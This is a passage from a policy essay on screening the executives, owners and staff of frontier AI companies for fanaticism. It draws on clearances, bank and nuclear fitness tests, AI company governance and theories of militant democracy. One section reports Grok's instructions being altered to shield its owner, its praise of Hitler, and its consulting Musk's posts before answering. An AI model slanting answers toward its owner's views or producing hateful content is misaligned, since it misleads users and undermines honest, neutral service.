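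California law complicates both schemes, and most frontier labs have their headquarters there. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer who commissions an outside report on someone must describe the inquiry in writing, get written permission and let the person request a copy. In Senate testimony cited in a Just Security article, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, said these duties can keep companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. The article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs.

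Both solutions would weaken a protection against mistakes. If an investigator confuses an engineer with a suspect of the same name, a copy of the report might reveal the error, but a recommendation alone would not. The article proposes no appeal to replace this protection, whereas an applicant for a government clearance gets a review.

### Sorting people by nationality

A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department took the much cruder approach of restricting access by nationality. On June 12, 2026, it told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched off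 both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and thought the method too minor to justify a recall. If that was the reason, nationality had little to do with the danger, since the method would work just as well for an American.

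Screening people by nationality has some logic as a defense against spying, because a foreign government can put pressure on its citizens abroad, especially if their families still live at home. But nationality is a blunt measure, and even the rules for exporting weapons technology don't always rely on it alone. Just Security notes that one provision lets companies share technical data with some foreign employees after screening them for "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business there. A rule based only on nationality could also exclude much of the field's talent. The article cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad.

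Nationality is almost useless for identifying fanatics. A ban on foreigners would exclude an Iranian engineer who fled the theocracy but admit an American who wants to establish one.

### Which fanatics a clearance would catch

An investigation modeled on SEAD-4 would stop some fanatics. A recent conviction for political violence would probably disqualify an applicant, and so might lying on the form about belonging to a violent group, because adjudicators treat deliberate falsehoods there as serious in themselves. Former colleagues might also remember threats that never reached a court. These are tests of conduct, and they give a company reasons it can state and defend.

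But fear of betrayal shaped the criteria. Much of the inquiry is about who could bribe, blackmail or pressure the applicant, and whether the applicant is careless or unstable. A true believer may have none of these weaknesses. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, passed secrets to Cuba for some 16 years before her arrest in 2001. She acted because she thought American policy toward Latin America was unjust, and she took no money beyond her expenses, so her finances showed no sign of spying. Montes was not necessarily a fanatic, but a fanatic could be just as hard to spot.

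Another weakness of the allegiance guideline is that it measures loyalty to one government. A fanatic who is devoted to the greatness of the United States and regards foreigners as vermin has no divided loyalty for an investigator to find. In a country that fanatics already rule, a loyalty check would favor them, as it did when the Soviet authorities carefully vetted people for devotion to the party. An American engineer with large debts and a mother in Shanghai, on the other hand, might fail the vetting. Refusing that engineer may be a sensible precaution against spying, but it does nothing to keep out fanatics.

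### Executives, owners and elected leaders

The clearance system vets employees more easily than the people who employ them. Before a company can do classified work, the government must approve the company itself. According to *A Security Clearance, a CEO, and Unanswered Questions* (Cash, 2026), by a former CIA lawyer, the manager accountable for security, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats then need personal clearances. A chief executive who fills the first of these roles would ordinarily need one. But the company may be able to formally exclude other executives and directors from classified matters. A controlling shareholder who would fail the vetting could therefore stay out of the classified work and still decide how the company trains and sells its AI.

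Foreign owners face a stricter rule. If a foreign interest could sway the company in ways that threaten classified information, the government can demand either limits on that owner's governance rights or a proxy agreement. The government can therefore use the clearance system to take power from an owner, but only to counter foreign influence.

A chief executive can also lose a security clearance and still run the company. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for frontier AI, and held a nuclear clearance from 2019 for the company's work with Los Alamos National Laboratory. In November 2026 he resigned over an affair with an executive at one of Nvidia's customers, whom US intelligence suspected of passing information to Beijing. Huang says he never thought she was a spy, and China denies any espionage. His clearance ended when he resigned. CBS News' *Jensen Huang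 said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026) reports that Nvidia reinstated him on November 23 and that he had no clearance as of December 4. The energy secretary said nobody had requested a new one, according to Inquisitr's *Wright says Jensen Huang 'quite unlikely' to get clearance back* (2026).

The case shows how much the vetting of powerful people depends on their own cooperation, though nothing in it suggests fanaticism. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) write in *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns* that Huang never reported the relationship and says officials never warned him about the woman. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance*, quotes a congressman who had questioned Huang and thought Huang knew "essentially nothing" about his clearance, including the duty to report foreign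 relationships. A junior engineer who ignored such rules would probably lose both the clearance and the job.

The most powerful people in government need no clearance. SEAD-4 does not apply to the president, the vice president, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices or the federal judges the president appoints. It covers the president's White House staff only as far as the president orders. In Britain, ministers and members of Parliament generally do not go through the security vetting that many officials and special advisers do, and the prime minister decides whom to appoint as a minister.

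These exemptions have a good democratic justification, because if an agency could deny a president access to secrets, its staff could in effect overrule an election. But the exemptions matter more as governments gain more control over AI. The June memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off an AI system the military depends on, or change it significantly without federal approval. This shifts some power from unvetted executives to a chain of command headed by a president who is exempt from vetting.

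## The case for fitness tests on executives and owners

In some dangerous industries, regulators vet the people at the top. A British bank cannot appoint a chief executive without a regulator's approval, and an American company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must satisfy the government about its character. Supporters of fitness tests would extend this idea to frontier AI. Anyone who wanted to run a leading AI company or own a controlling share would first have to convince an outside body that they were honest, competent and willing to follow rules.

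The main advantage of fitness tests is that they put the burden of proof on the candidate. Candidates for a licensed post have to show that they are fit for it, to officials who can demand documents and call former employers, while someone who distrusts a sitting chief executive usually has only gossip and a few leaked messages to go on. Fitness tests also mostly concern conduct, so they avoid much of the dispute over beliefs. Nobody seems to have drafted detailed rules of this kind for AI companies, and the best evidence comes from banking and nuclear power.

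### How Britain approves senior bankers

British taxpayers rescued several large banks in the financial crisis of 2008, and hardly any senior bankers faced punishment. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, decides on candidates for chief executive and chair, with the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA decides on candidates for certain other posts, such as head of compliance.

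The bank checks the candidate first. It looks for criminal convictions and contacts previous employers, and it may apply for approval only if it is satisfied that the person is "fit and proper". The regulator then makes its own inquiries, which can include an interview, and may approve the candidate only if it is satisfied too, so unresolved doubt counts against the candidate. The bank itself certifies less senior staff who could cause serious harm, and must renew each certificate every year.

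The FCA's *Fit and Proper test for Employees and Senior Personnel* (2026) has three main criteria: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. For the first, it lists 13 kinds of evidence, including criminal convictions, lost lawsuits over fraud or misconduct, disciplinary proceedings, running a business that became insolvent, and dismissal from a job or position of trust. The list also includes whether the person has been truthful with regulators and seems willing to follow their rules. A conviction does not automatically rule someone out, because the regulator considers how serious and how old it is, how relevant it is to the job, and whether the person has reformed. Unpaid court debts count against a candidate, but merely having little money does not.

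The list does not include politics or religion, but an unpopular opinion could still count against a candidate under "reputation", since the regulator asks whether the candidate's reputation might harm the bank. The FCA has tried to limit this. In guidance that took effect in September 2026, it accepts that people may lawfully express controversial or offensive views in private life without becoming unfit, but it does not extend this to threats of violence.

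Approval can end at any time. A bank must tell the regulator if it finds grounds for withdrawing someone's approval, and the regulator can then withdraw it or ban the person from the industry. The regulator rarely refuses new candidates formally, because a bank that learns of its doubts will usually withdraw the application. This makes it hard for outsiders to know how many unfit people the test stops.

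If the regulator intends to refuse a candidate, it gives them written reasons and a chance to reply. After a final decision, the candidate can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, a court independent of both regulators. The tribunal can send a refusal or a ban back for reconsideration but cannot approve the candidate itself.

The case of Jes Staley, who ran Barclays from 2015 to 2021, tested much of this system. In 2018 regulators fined him for trying to identify the author of an anonymous whistleblowing letter, but let him keep his job. In 2019 Barclays told the FCA, in a letter Staley had approved, that he had not been close to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and that their last contact came well before he joined the bank. Emails later contradicted both statements. In 2023 the FCA decided to fine Staley and ban him from senior posts. The tribunal reduced the fine but upheld the ban in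 June 2025, almost six years after Barclays sent its letter.

So the regime can deal with a powerful man who misleads his regulator, given enough time, but it has been worse at spotting trouble in advance. Under an earlier version of the test, officials interviewed Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, and approved him in 2010 as chair of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank had a £1.5 billion capital shortfall, and Flowers told a parliamentary committee that its assets were about £3 billion, when they were actually £47 billion.

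British law also applies to owners. Anyone who wants 10 percent or more of a bank needs the regulator's approval first, and the regulator considers the buyer's reputation as well as their money. A court can order the sale of shares bought in breach of these rules. American casino regulators can be just as tough on owners. In 1985 New Jersey refused to license Hilton's nearly finished casino, partly because of the company's long relationship with a lawyer linked to organized crime, and Hilton sold the building.

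### Character in nuclear licensing

The Atomic Energy Act lets the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consider an applicant's character along with its technical and financial qualifications. This power mattered most after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when one of the plant's two reactors partly melted. The other reactor was undamaged, but it stayed shut for more than six years while the Commission examined, among other things, whether to trust the company that ran the plant.

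Evidence of dishonesty kept turning up. Before the accident, operators of the damaged reactor had falsified tests of how fast cooling water was leaking. The operating company pleaded guilty to one criminal charge over this in 1984 and did not contest six others. In 1981, two shift supervisors at the undamaged reactor cheated on their licensing exams. Critics also accused the parent company's president of misleading a congressman about what the staff had understood on the day of the accident.

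In 1985 the commissioners voted four to one to let the reactor restart. They wanted reasonable assurance that the company would run it safely and obey the rules, and they considered only conduct relevant to this: candor, truthfulness, willingness to follow regulations, and acceptance of responsibility for public safety. They looked at the whole pattern of behavior, including the steps the company had taken to fix its problems. By then it had moved the plant to a new subsidiary and replaced many of the managers.

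An AI regulator could use almost the same list, which would include falsified safety tests and misleading answers to officials but not a founder's opinions. It could also use the same kind of pressure. Because a closed reactor costs money every day, its owner had a strong reason to replace the managers. An AI company that could not release new models would have a strong reason to do the same.

### Who has judged AI leaders so far

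No official does anything comparable for AI, and the job has fallen to colleagues and directors. In September 2017, the founders of OpenAI were arguing over who would control a planned for-profit company. Two founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, emailed Elon Musk and Sam Altman under the title "Honest Thoughts". They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", in which one person rules through artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks). They wrote that the proposed plan could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also reports that they doubted Musk's assurances that he did not want such control, because he had shown them during the negotiation that it was extremely important to him.

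In the same email, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. They knew Musk and Altman well and were judging them by recent conduct, as a good regulator would try to do. But they had no way to check the answers, and they were bargaining over power themselves. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a rival, xAI, in 2023. Altman became OpenAI's chief executive.

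OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with them. A revolt by staff and investors brought him back within days, and it has tended to overshadow the question of whether the directors were right. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a law firm hired by OpenAI to review the episode found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The firm also concluded that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

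More of the evidence came out in October 2025, when Sutskever confirmed in a deposition that he had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the memo's material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the other people involved. He said the affair had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge. A *New Yorker* investigation drew on his memos and others by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

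*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati, testifying under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, told lawyers Altman had once said the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's shift away from its original purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman is fit for the job.

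A British-style regulator would have had to investigate, because dismissal from a position of trust and lack of candor are both on its list. It could have compelled witnesses to produce their evidence in 2023, whereas the public had to wait for a lawsuit. If it had withdrawn Altman's approval, staff could not have restored it by threatening to resign. It might also have cleared him, since several of his accusers were rivals or had fallen out with him. Either result would have carried more weight than a vote by four directors who explained themselves in one sentence. These accusations are about honesty, and none of them suggests that Altman is a fanatic.

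### Who can remove them now

Many directors of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI's commercial board also sit on that board, so they would largely be checking themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, observes the commercial board without a vote.

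Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and its seven founders control the election of the other three through a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), this share votes the way the public's shares do if most of the founders cannot agree, and it disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

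On paper, the trust's directors could therefore outvote the others and dismiss Amodei, but in practice their position has been weaker. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) reports that in early October, before the flotation, one of the trust's four seats was empty and the chief executive could break a tied vote. The agreement that governs the trust is not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock market filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has also used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations.

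The trust moves the question of character to its five trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, called their selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped pick the first trustees, who now elect their successors. No outside body has to approve any of them, whereas a British bank needs outside approval to appoint its chair.

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta because his special shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed ending this arrangement, and his votes have defeated every proposal. A fitness rule for owners would make the most difference at a company like this, since nobody inside it can remove the person in charge.

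American law has one fitness test for the heads of public companies. If an executive commits securities fraud, the Securities and Exchange Commission can ask a court to bar that person from serving as an officer or director on grounds of unfitness. It sought such a bar against Musk in 2018 over his tweets about taking Tesla private. Two days later Musk settled without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to step down as chair for three years but remaining chief executive. The test exists to protect investors, so it would not cover a chief executive who endangered other people but not shareholders.

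### Whether an owner's outlook reaches the model

Fitness tests for owners matter more if an owner's views affect the AI. The best public evidence on whether they do comes from Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had a series of embarrassing episodes in 2025.

In February users discovered that Grok's written instructions included one to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had promoted for years, in answers to unrelated questions. The company said someone had altered the instructions without authorization, but it never publicly identified the person.

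A worse incident followed in July. Musk had complained that Grok was too politically correct, and xAI added a line to Grok's instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed a software update that had restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering.

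The clearest link to Musk's own opinions came in the same week. Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and polarization. Musk called this idiotic and promised to fix it, and by the next day the answer was low birth rates, one of his favorite causes. The *New York Times* tested successive versions of Grok's instructions with 41 political questions and found that, by July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left.

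These episodes show that a few people at xAI could, within a day, change what Grok told millions of users, and that on at least one subject the change followed a public complaint from the owner. Nobody has produced evidence that Musk ordered the South Africa change, so his role in it is an inference. The praise of Hitler looks more like carelessness than a plan. Most of the known changes were to the written instructions, which the company can replace in minutes. Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether an owner has shaped a model's weights through training.

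An owner's beliefs may affect a model's behavior even if the owner gives no order. When users asked Grok 4 about subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found nothing in the model's instructions that called for it. He guessed that Grok looked for Musk's opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. The company gave much the same explanation and changed the instructions. None of this makes Musk a fanatic, but if a fanatic owned such a company, the owner's beliefs could easily affect the model's behavior.

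### What the 2026 proposals would vet

The United States spent much of 2026 debating how to regulate frontier AI, and nearly all of the debate was about models. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body based on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies would submit each model for tests of dangerous abilities up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling in the United States.

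The Trump administration considered a similar watchdog that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it stalled.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would create licensed private auditors to verify AI companies' safety claims. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model even while the company was still developing it. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) says this is too weak and calls for a mandatory decision on every frontier model before release. He also complains that the government's treatment of AI companies already seems to depend on personal relationships, which would be a problem if the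 same government judged executives.

The companies' own proposals have the same focus. OpenAI's would have the government evaluate models before release but not let it block them, while Anthropic's would let it block or reverse a release. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI also suggests yearly outside audits of a company's internal controls and governance structures. These audits come closest to examining the people at the top, but the auditor would check the company's compliance with safety requirements, so a company with a dangerous chief executive could still get a good report.

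The FINRA comparison makes the omission odd, because FINRA vets people. Anyone who sells securities for a member firm must register with FINRA, submit fingerprints and disclose criminal convictions and past discipline. A felony conviction normally disqualifies a person for ten years. A FINRA for AI could register chief executives, directors and large owners in the same way, with few new ideas. Nguyen and colleagues list five unresolved problems with the planned body, including who pays for it and how it would protect secrets, but they don't include the question of who runs the AI companies.

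### A fanatic with a clean record

If Congress added such a register, it would probably catch some liars, fraudsters and people with a violent past, a few of whom might be fanatics. But a sincere fanatic may be truthful, skilled and solvent. The British test covers whether a candidate seems willing to comply with the rules, and a fanatic can comply fully while planning to stop once the rules no longer matter.

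The man later known as Pol Pot taught history and French literature at a private college in Phnom Penh in the late 1950s. Former pupils remembered him as gentle and polite. He was already working in secret for the Communist underground, but a check of his criminal record and references would have turned up little. Martin Luther King Jr. was arrested more than 20 times. A sensible regulator would have asked King about the circumstances and might well have passed him, but it would have had no reason to question Pol Pot.

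The regulator could still act once a fanatic in office began to deceive it or break the rules. That works in banking because the state remains stronger than any banker, even when a case takes six years. A fanatic who controlled a sufficiently powerful AI might escape the regulator's control sooner than that.

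## The dispute over excluding people for their beliefs

Liberal democracies are wary of screening people for their beliefs, even though a regulator who looked only at conduct would have passed the young Pol Pot. The US Constitution forbids any religious test for public office, so the government could not require a future defense secretary to say whether a holy book can be wrong, although certainty of that kind is part of the fanatical triad. California forbids employers, including the AI labs based there, from controlling their staff's political activities or affiliations. These rules rest on the idea that people should answer for their actions rather than their thoughts. Some of the best-known arguments for an exception came from writers who had left Central Europe because of the Nazis.

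### When to stop tolerating the intolerant

In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper described what he called the paradox of tolerance, that if a society tolerates even those who want to end tolerance, they will destroy it. He thought suppression "most unwise" as long as argument and public opinion could keep such people in check, though the note is often quoted as permission to silence anyone intolerant. He believed society needs the right to use force because some movements forbid their followers to listen to arguments and teach them to reply with "their fists or pistols". Yet the same note ends by saying that any movement preaching intolerance puts itself outside the law. A judge could therefore cite the note either for waiting until a movement poses a real danger or for acting against it because of what it preaches.

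Karl Loewenstein, a lawyer who had lost his post in Munich and moved to the United States, argued in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937) that fascism was mainly a technique for taking power, and that it worked because democracies granted their enemies every legal freedom. He called democratic procedure "the Trojan horse by which the enemy enters the city". He surveyed the countermeasures European states had adopted, such as bans on party militias and political uniforms. Many of these targeted methods; a ban on uniforms, for example, applies whatever the wearer believes. But Loewenstein also accepted the temporary suspension of basic rights. He wanted "disciplined authority, by liberal-minded men", but said little about how to keep other men from using it.

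John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that an intolerant sect has no right to complain when others deny it a freedom that it would deny them. But he held that others may restrict the sect's freedom only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Rawls was hopeful that a sect living under just institutions would gradually come to value freedom, unless it grew too strong too quickly.

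Popper and Rawls could argue for waiting to restrict intolerant movements because a small movement usually has to win followers before it can threaten a state. Frontier AI may weaken that assumption, because even a sect of ten people might include an engineer who can copy model weights. Rawls's condition for restricting the intolerant could therefore be met much earlier for jobs with that kind of access than for a political party.

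Excluding someone from such a job also harms them less than banning their speech or political activity would. Nobody has a right to run a frontier AI company, and someone who is turned down can still publish, vote and organize. This is the best reply to the objection that excluding people for their beliefs is wrong in principle, and it is a good one as long as the screening covers only a few very powerful positions. It is weaker if every laboratory and government office uses the same test, because people would then have to hide their opinions to have a career.

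### What Germany requires before banning a party

Germany wrote a version of militant democracy into its constitution in 1949. A party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behavior show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party, and only the federal government or one of the two chambers of parliament can ask it to. The court banned a Nazi successor party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956, and has banned none since.

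The court set out its modern test in 2017, when it refused to ban the NPD, a small neo-Nazi party. The judges explained that a party cannot be banned for its opinions alone. The applicant must show that the party opposes human dignity, democracy or the rule of law, and that it is working toward its goal in a planned way. The applicant must also give concrete evidence that the party could succeed, but does not have to prove violence, crime or immediate danger. The judges found that the NPD wanted to abolish the democratic order and was working to do so. But they thought it was too weak to succeed, since it had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in any state parliament.

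This falls between a belief test and a conduct test, because it requires organized effort, but that effort may be entirely legal. The constitution has a similar rule for individuals, which is closer to screening. The court can strip people of certain basic rights if they abuse those rights to fight the democratic order, and can bar them from public office. Governments have asked for this only four times, and the court has never agreed.

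The AfD (Alternative for Germany), a far-right party that came second in the 2025 national election, is too strong to escape a ban on the grounds of weakness, so the legal argument is mostly about its aims. In June 2026 a civil liberties group, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, concluded in an opinion of about 1,500 pages that the party is unconstitutional, as *Bundestagsabgeordnete drängen nach Gutachten auf AfD-Verbotsprüfung* (2026) reports. In August at least 1,051 jurists called for immediate proceedings to ban the party, according to n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). They accuse it of policies that violate human dignity and democracy.

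Many politicians are unconvinced that the AfD should be banned. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* collects their arguments and includes a May 2026 poll in which 47 percent of Germans opposed a ban and 38 percent supported one. Chancellor Friedrich Merz calls the legal hurdles "very, very high". Markus Söder, who leads Bavaria's governing party, fears a ban would turn the AfD into martyrs. The law professor Frauke Rostalski says it would not resolve voters' worries about migration and the economy. The defense minister and the premier of Baden-Württemberg want to proceed only against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing in four eastern states.

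The question became more urgent after the AfD's success in Saxony-Anhalt's September election, which gave the party its first state premier in December. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Bundesrat* reports that ten of the sixteen states want a working group to examine banning the party and other measures, such as ending its public funding. The upper house is due to vote on the proposal on December 18, and the group would report by November 2027. Tim Klüssendorf, general secretary of the Social Democrats, warned that anyone who relies on argument alone risks being swept away by the AfD. Boris Rhein, the conservative premier of Hesse, expects a ban attempt to fail and would rather beat the party politically. In Popper's terms, the two disagree about whether argument and public opinion can still keep the party in check.

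Even if the working group recommends a ban, the court case could take several more years. The delay protects a party from a hasty government, but it would be far too long when removing a fanatic from an AI company.

### The abolitionist objection

The argument so far rests on the assumption that we can recognize the intolerant. Critics of the word "fanatic" reply that powerful people have always used it for those who threaten their position. The social theorist Alberto Toscano traces this habit in *Fanaticism* (2010). Martin Luther applied an earlier version of the label to the preacher Thomas Müntzer, who joined the German peasants' revolt of 1525, and later writers applied it to French revolutionaries and to colonized peoples who rebelled. Toscano argues that the label marks opponents as people one cannot reason with, so nobody has to answer their demands. In 1867 the British rulers of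 India also gave the label legal force in parts of the Punjab, with a law that let officials try "fanatics" for murder and execute them without appeal.

This history shows that the label is easy to abuse, but some people given it deserved it. Müntzer, for example, preached that the godless had no right to live unless the elect granted them one.

The political scientist Joel Olson went further and defended zealotry itself. *The Freshness of Fanaticism* (2007) describes it as a political strategy in which the zealot draws a line between friends and enemies and pushes the moderates in between to choose a side. His example was the American campaign to abolish slavery. Moderate politics had kept slavery off the agenda, so much so that the House of Representatives automatically set aside antislavery petitions from 1836 to 1844. Olson argued that the abolitionists' refusal to compromise served democracy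 because they wanted to extend it to the people whom compromise left enslaved.

The triad would give different results for different campaigners. William Lloyd Garrison founded the antislavery newspaper *The Liberator* in 1831 and announced in its first issue that he did not wish "to think, or speak, or write, with moderation" about slavery. Later that year, Georgia's legislature offered $5,000 for his arrest and conviction. In 1854 he publicly burned a copy of the Constitution. He was clearly certain of his views and divided people into sides, but he was also a pacifist who rejected violence even in self-defense. A screener who excluded only people with high levels of all three components would pass him, while one who added up the scores might not.

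John Brown would fail a screen for fanaticism. In 1856 he led a group that dragged five proslavery settlers from their homes in Kansas and killed them with swords. Three years later he raided the federal armory at Harpers Ferry, hoping to start a slave uprising, and Virginia hanged him. On the day he died he wrote that only blood would purge "the crimes of this guilty land". He treated his hostages at Harpers Ferry politely, so he may not have thought all his enemies beyond redemption. Still, he was about as certain as a person can be and was willing to kill unarmed men.

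Brown was right about slavery when most of his respectable contemporaries were wrong, and some readers will think this counts against the triad. But a screener does not have to decide who was right. Someone can admire Brown's cause, and even defend the raid, without wanting him in sole charge of a superintelligent AI. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and greatly admired Brown, refused to join the raid.

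Martin Luther King Jr. is the critics' strongest example, because a good definition of fanaticism would not have protected him from the officials in a position to screen him in 1963. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is obviously right that he was no fanatic. But two days after his speech at the March on Washington, the FBI's head of domestic intelligence described him in a memo as the "most dangerous Negro of the future in this Nation".

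Such officials also did not apply the same standards to the other side. In 1856 Preston Brooks, a congressman from South Carolina, beat an antislavery senator unconscious with a cane in the Senate chamber. The House failed to expel him, a court fined him $300, and after he resigned, his voters promptly reelected him.

### Whether philosophers have a better definition

A more precise definition might leave officials less room for prejudice. The philosopher Paul Katsafanas offers one in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (2019). Older accounts, from writers such as Locke and Kant, described the fanatic as someone with an unshakable commitment who refuses to examine it rationally. Katsafanas objects that a peaceful and tolerant person could fit this description. In his account, fanatics have at least one sacred value, which they will not trade against anything else or seriously question. They need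 to treat this value as unconditional to hold their sense of self together. They feel the value is threatened if others do not accept it, and they identify with a group that shares it.

This explains why most people with sacred values are harmless. Most parents would not sell a child at any price, but they don't feel threatened when strangers raise children differently. The definition also doesn't depend on which values are good, so a government couldn't use it to declare a cause fanatical in itself.

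Identifying a fanatic depends on knowing why a person holds a value, which is very hard to see from outside. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison had a sacred value and a group that shared it. The best evidence of whether his identity also depended on the struggle came in 1865, when slavery ended. He declared his work as an abolitionist finished, tried to dissolve the country's main antislavery society and closed his newspaper. Someone who needed the fight would probably have found a way to continue it. But a screener in 1831 would not have had this evidence, which came 34 years later.

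Quassim Cassam, in *Extremism* (2021), distinguishes extreme ideologies, extreme methods and an extremist mindset, which includes a preoccupation with purity and a hatred of compromise. The distinction is useful because a person can have one without the others. Garrison hated compromise but used peaceful methods. Cassam's account of fanatics, however, includes a moral judgment. He says fanatics have unwarranted contempt for other people's ideals and interests, and trample on them in pursuit of their own "perverted" ideals.

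Cassam's definition rightly doesn't count abolitionists as fanatics, because a slaveholder's interest in owning people deserved contempt. But someone has to decide which ideals are perverted, and in the 1850s that would have been a Congress with many slaveholders. The definition can help a fair-minded person think clearly, but it does much less to restrain someone who is unfair.

### Can liberals be fanatics too?

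The fanaticism essay recommends classical liberalism as an antidote, especially the rule of law, separation of powers and universal rights. In the comments, a Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student in sociology objected that danger also comes from confident, systematic worldviews whose adherents consider them rational and benevolent. The student argued that the essay should examine liberal and technocratic thinking as closely as extremism. The student's main example was the anti-communist purge in Indonesia in 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people and had encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers.

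Althaus agreed that the United States bears substantial responsibility for these killings. But he blamed fanatical anti-communism, whose adherents saw a struggle between good and evil and accepted any means of winning it. In his view, liberal democracies had betrayed their own principles, and we can condemn what they did on the basis of those principles.

Another commenter pointed out that Marxists defend communism in the same way, by saying that Stalin betrayed it. Althaus replied that liberal democracies usually have to get around their own safeguards to commit atrocities, which is why the CIA hid its operations from Congress and the public. Althaus argued that a party that concentrates all power in itself and suppresses its class enemies, by contrast, is following Leninist doctrine.

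The contrast is real but oversimplified. A third commenter recalled that nineteenth-century British officials openly used classical liberal ideas to justify doing little about major famines. Althaus accepted the commenter's more general warning that liberals should not assume they are safe from error.

His answer on Indonesia also creates a problem for screening, because screeners are likely to miss fanaticism that their own society regards as common sense. If anti-communism was the fanatical ideology, many of the fanatics were respectable officials whom their governments had already vetted. Robert Martens, who worked at the US embassy in Jakarta, said in 1990 that he had supplied lists of several thousand Communists during the purge. A screening panel in Washington in 1965 would have looked for people who were soft on communism and passed anyone who hated communists too much, because that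 belief was close to official policy.

### Cultists and zealots in the AI debate

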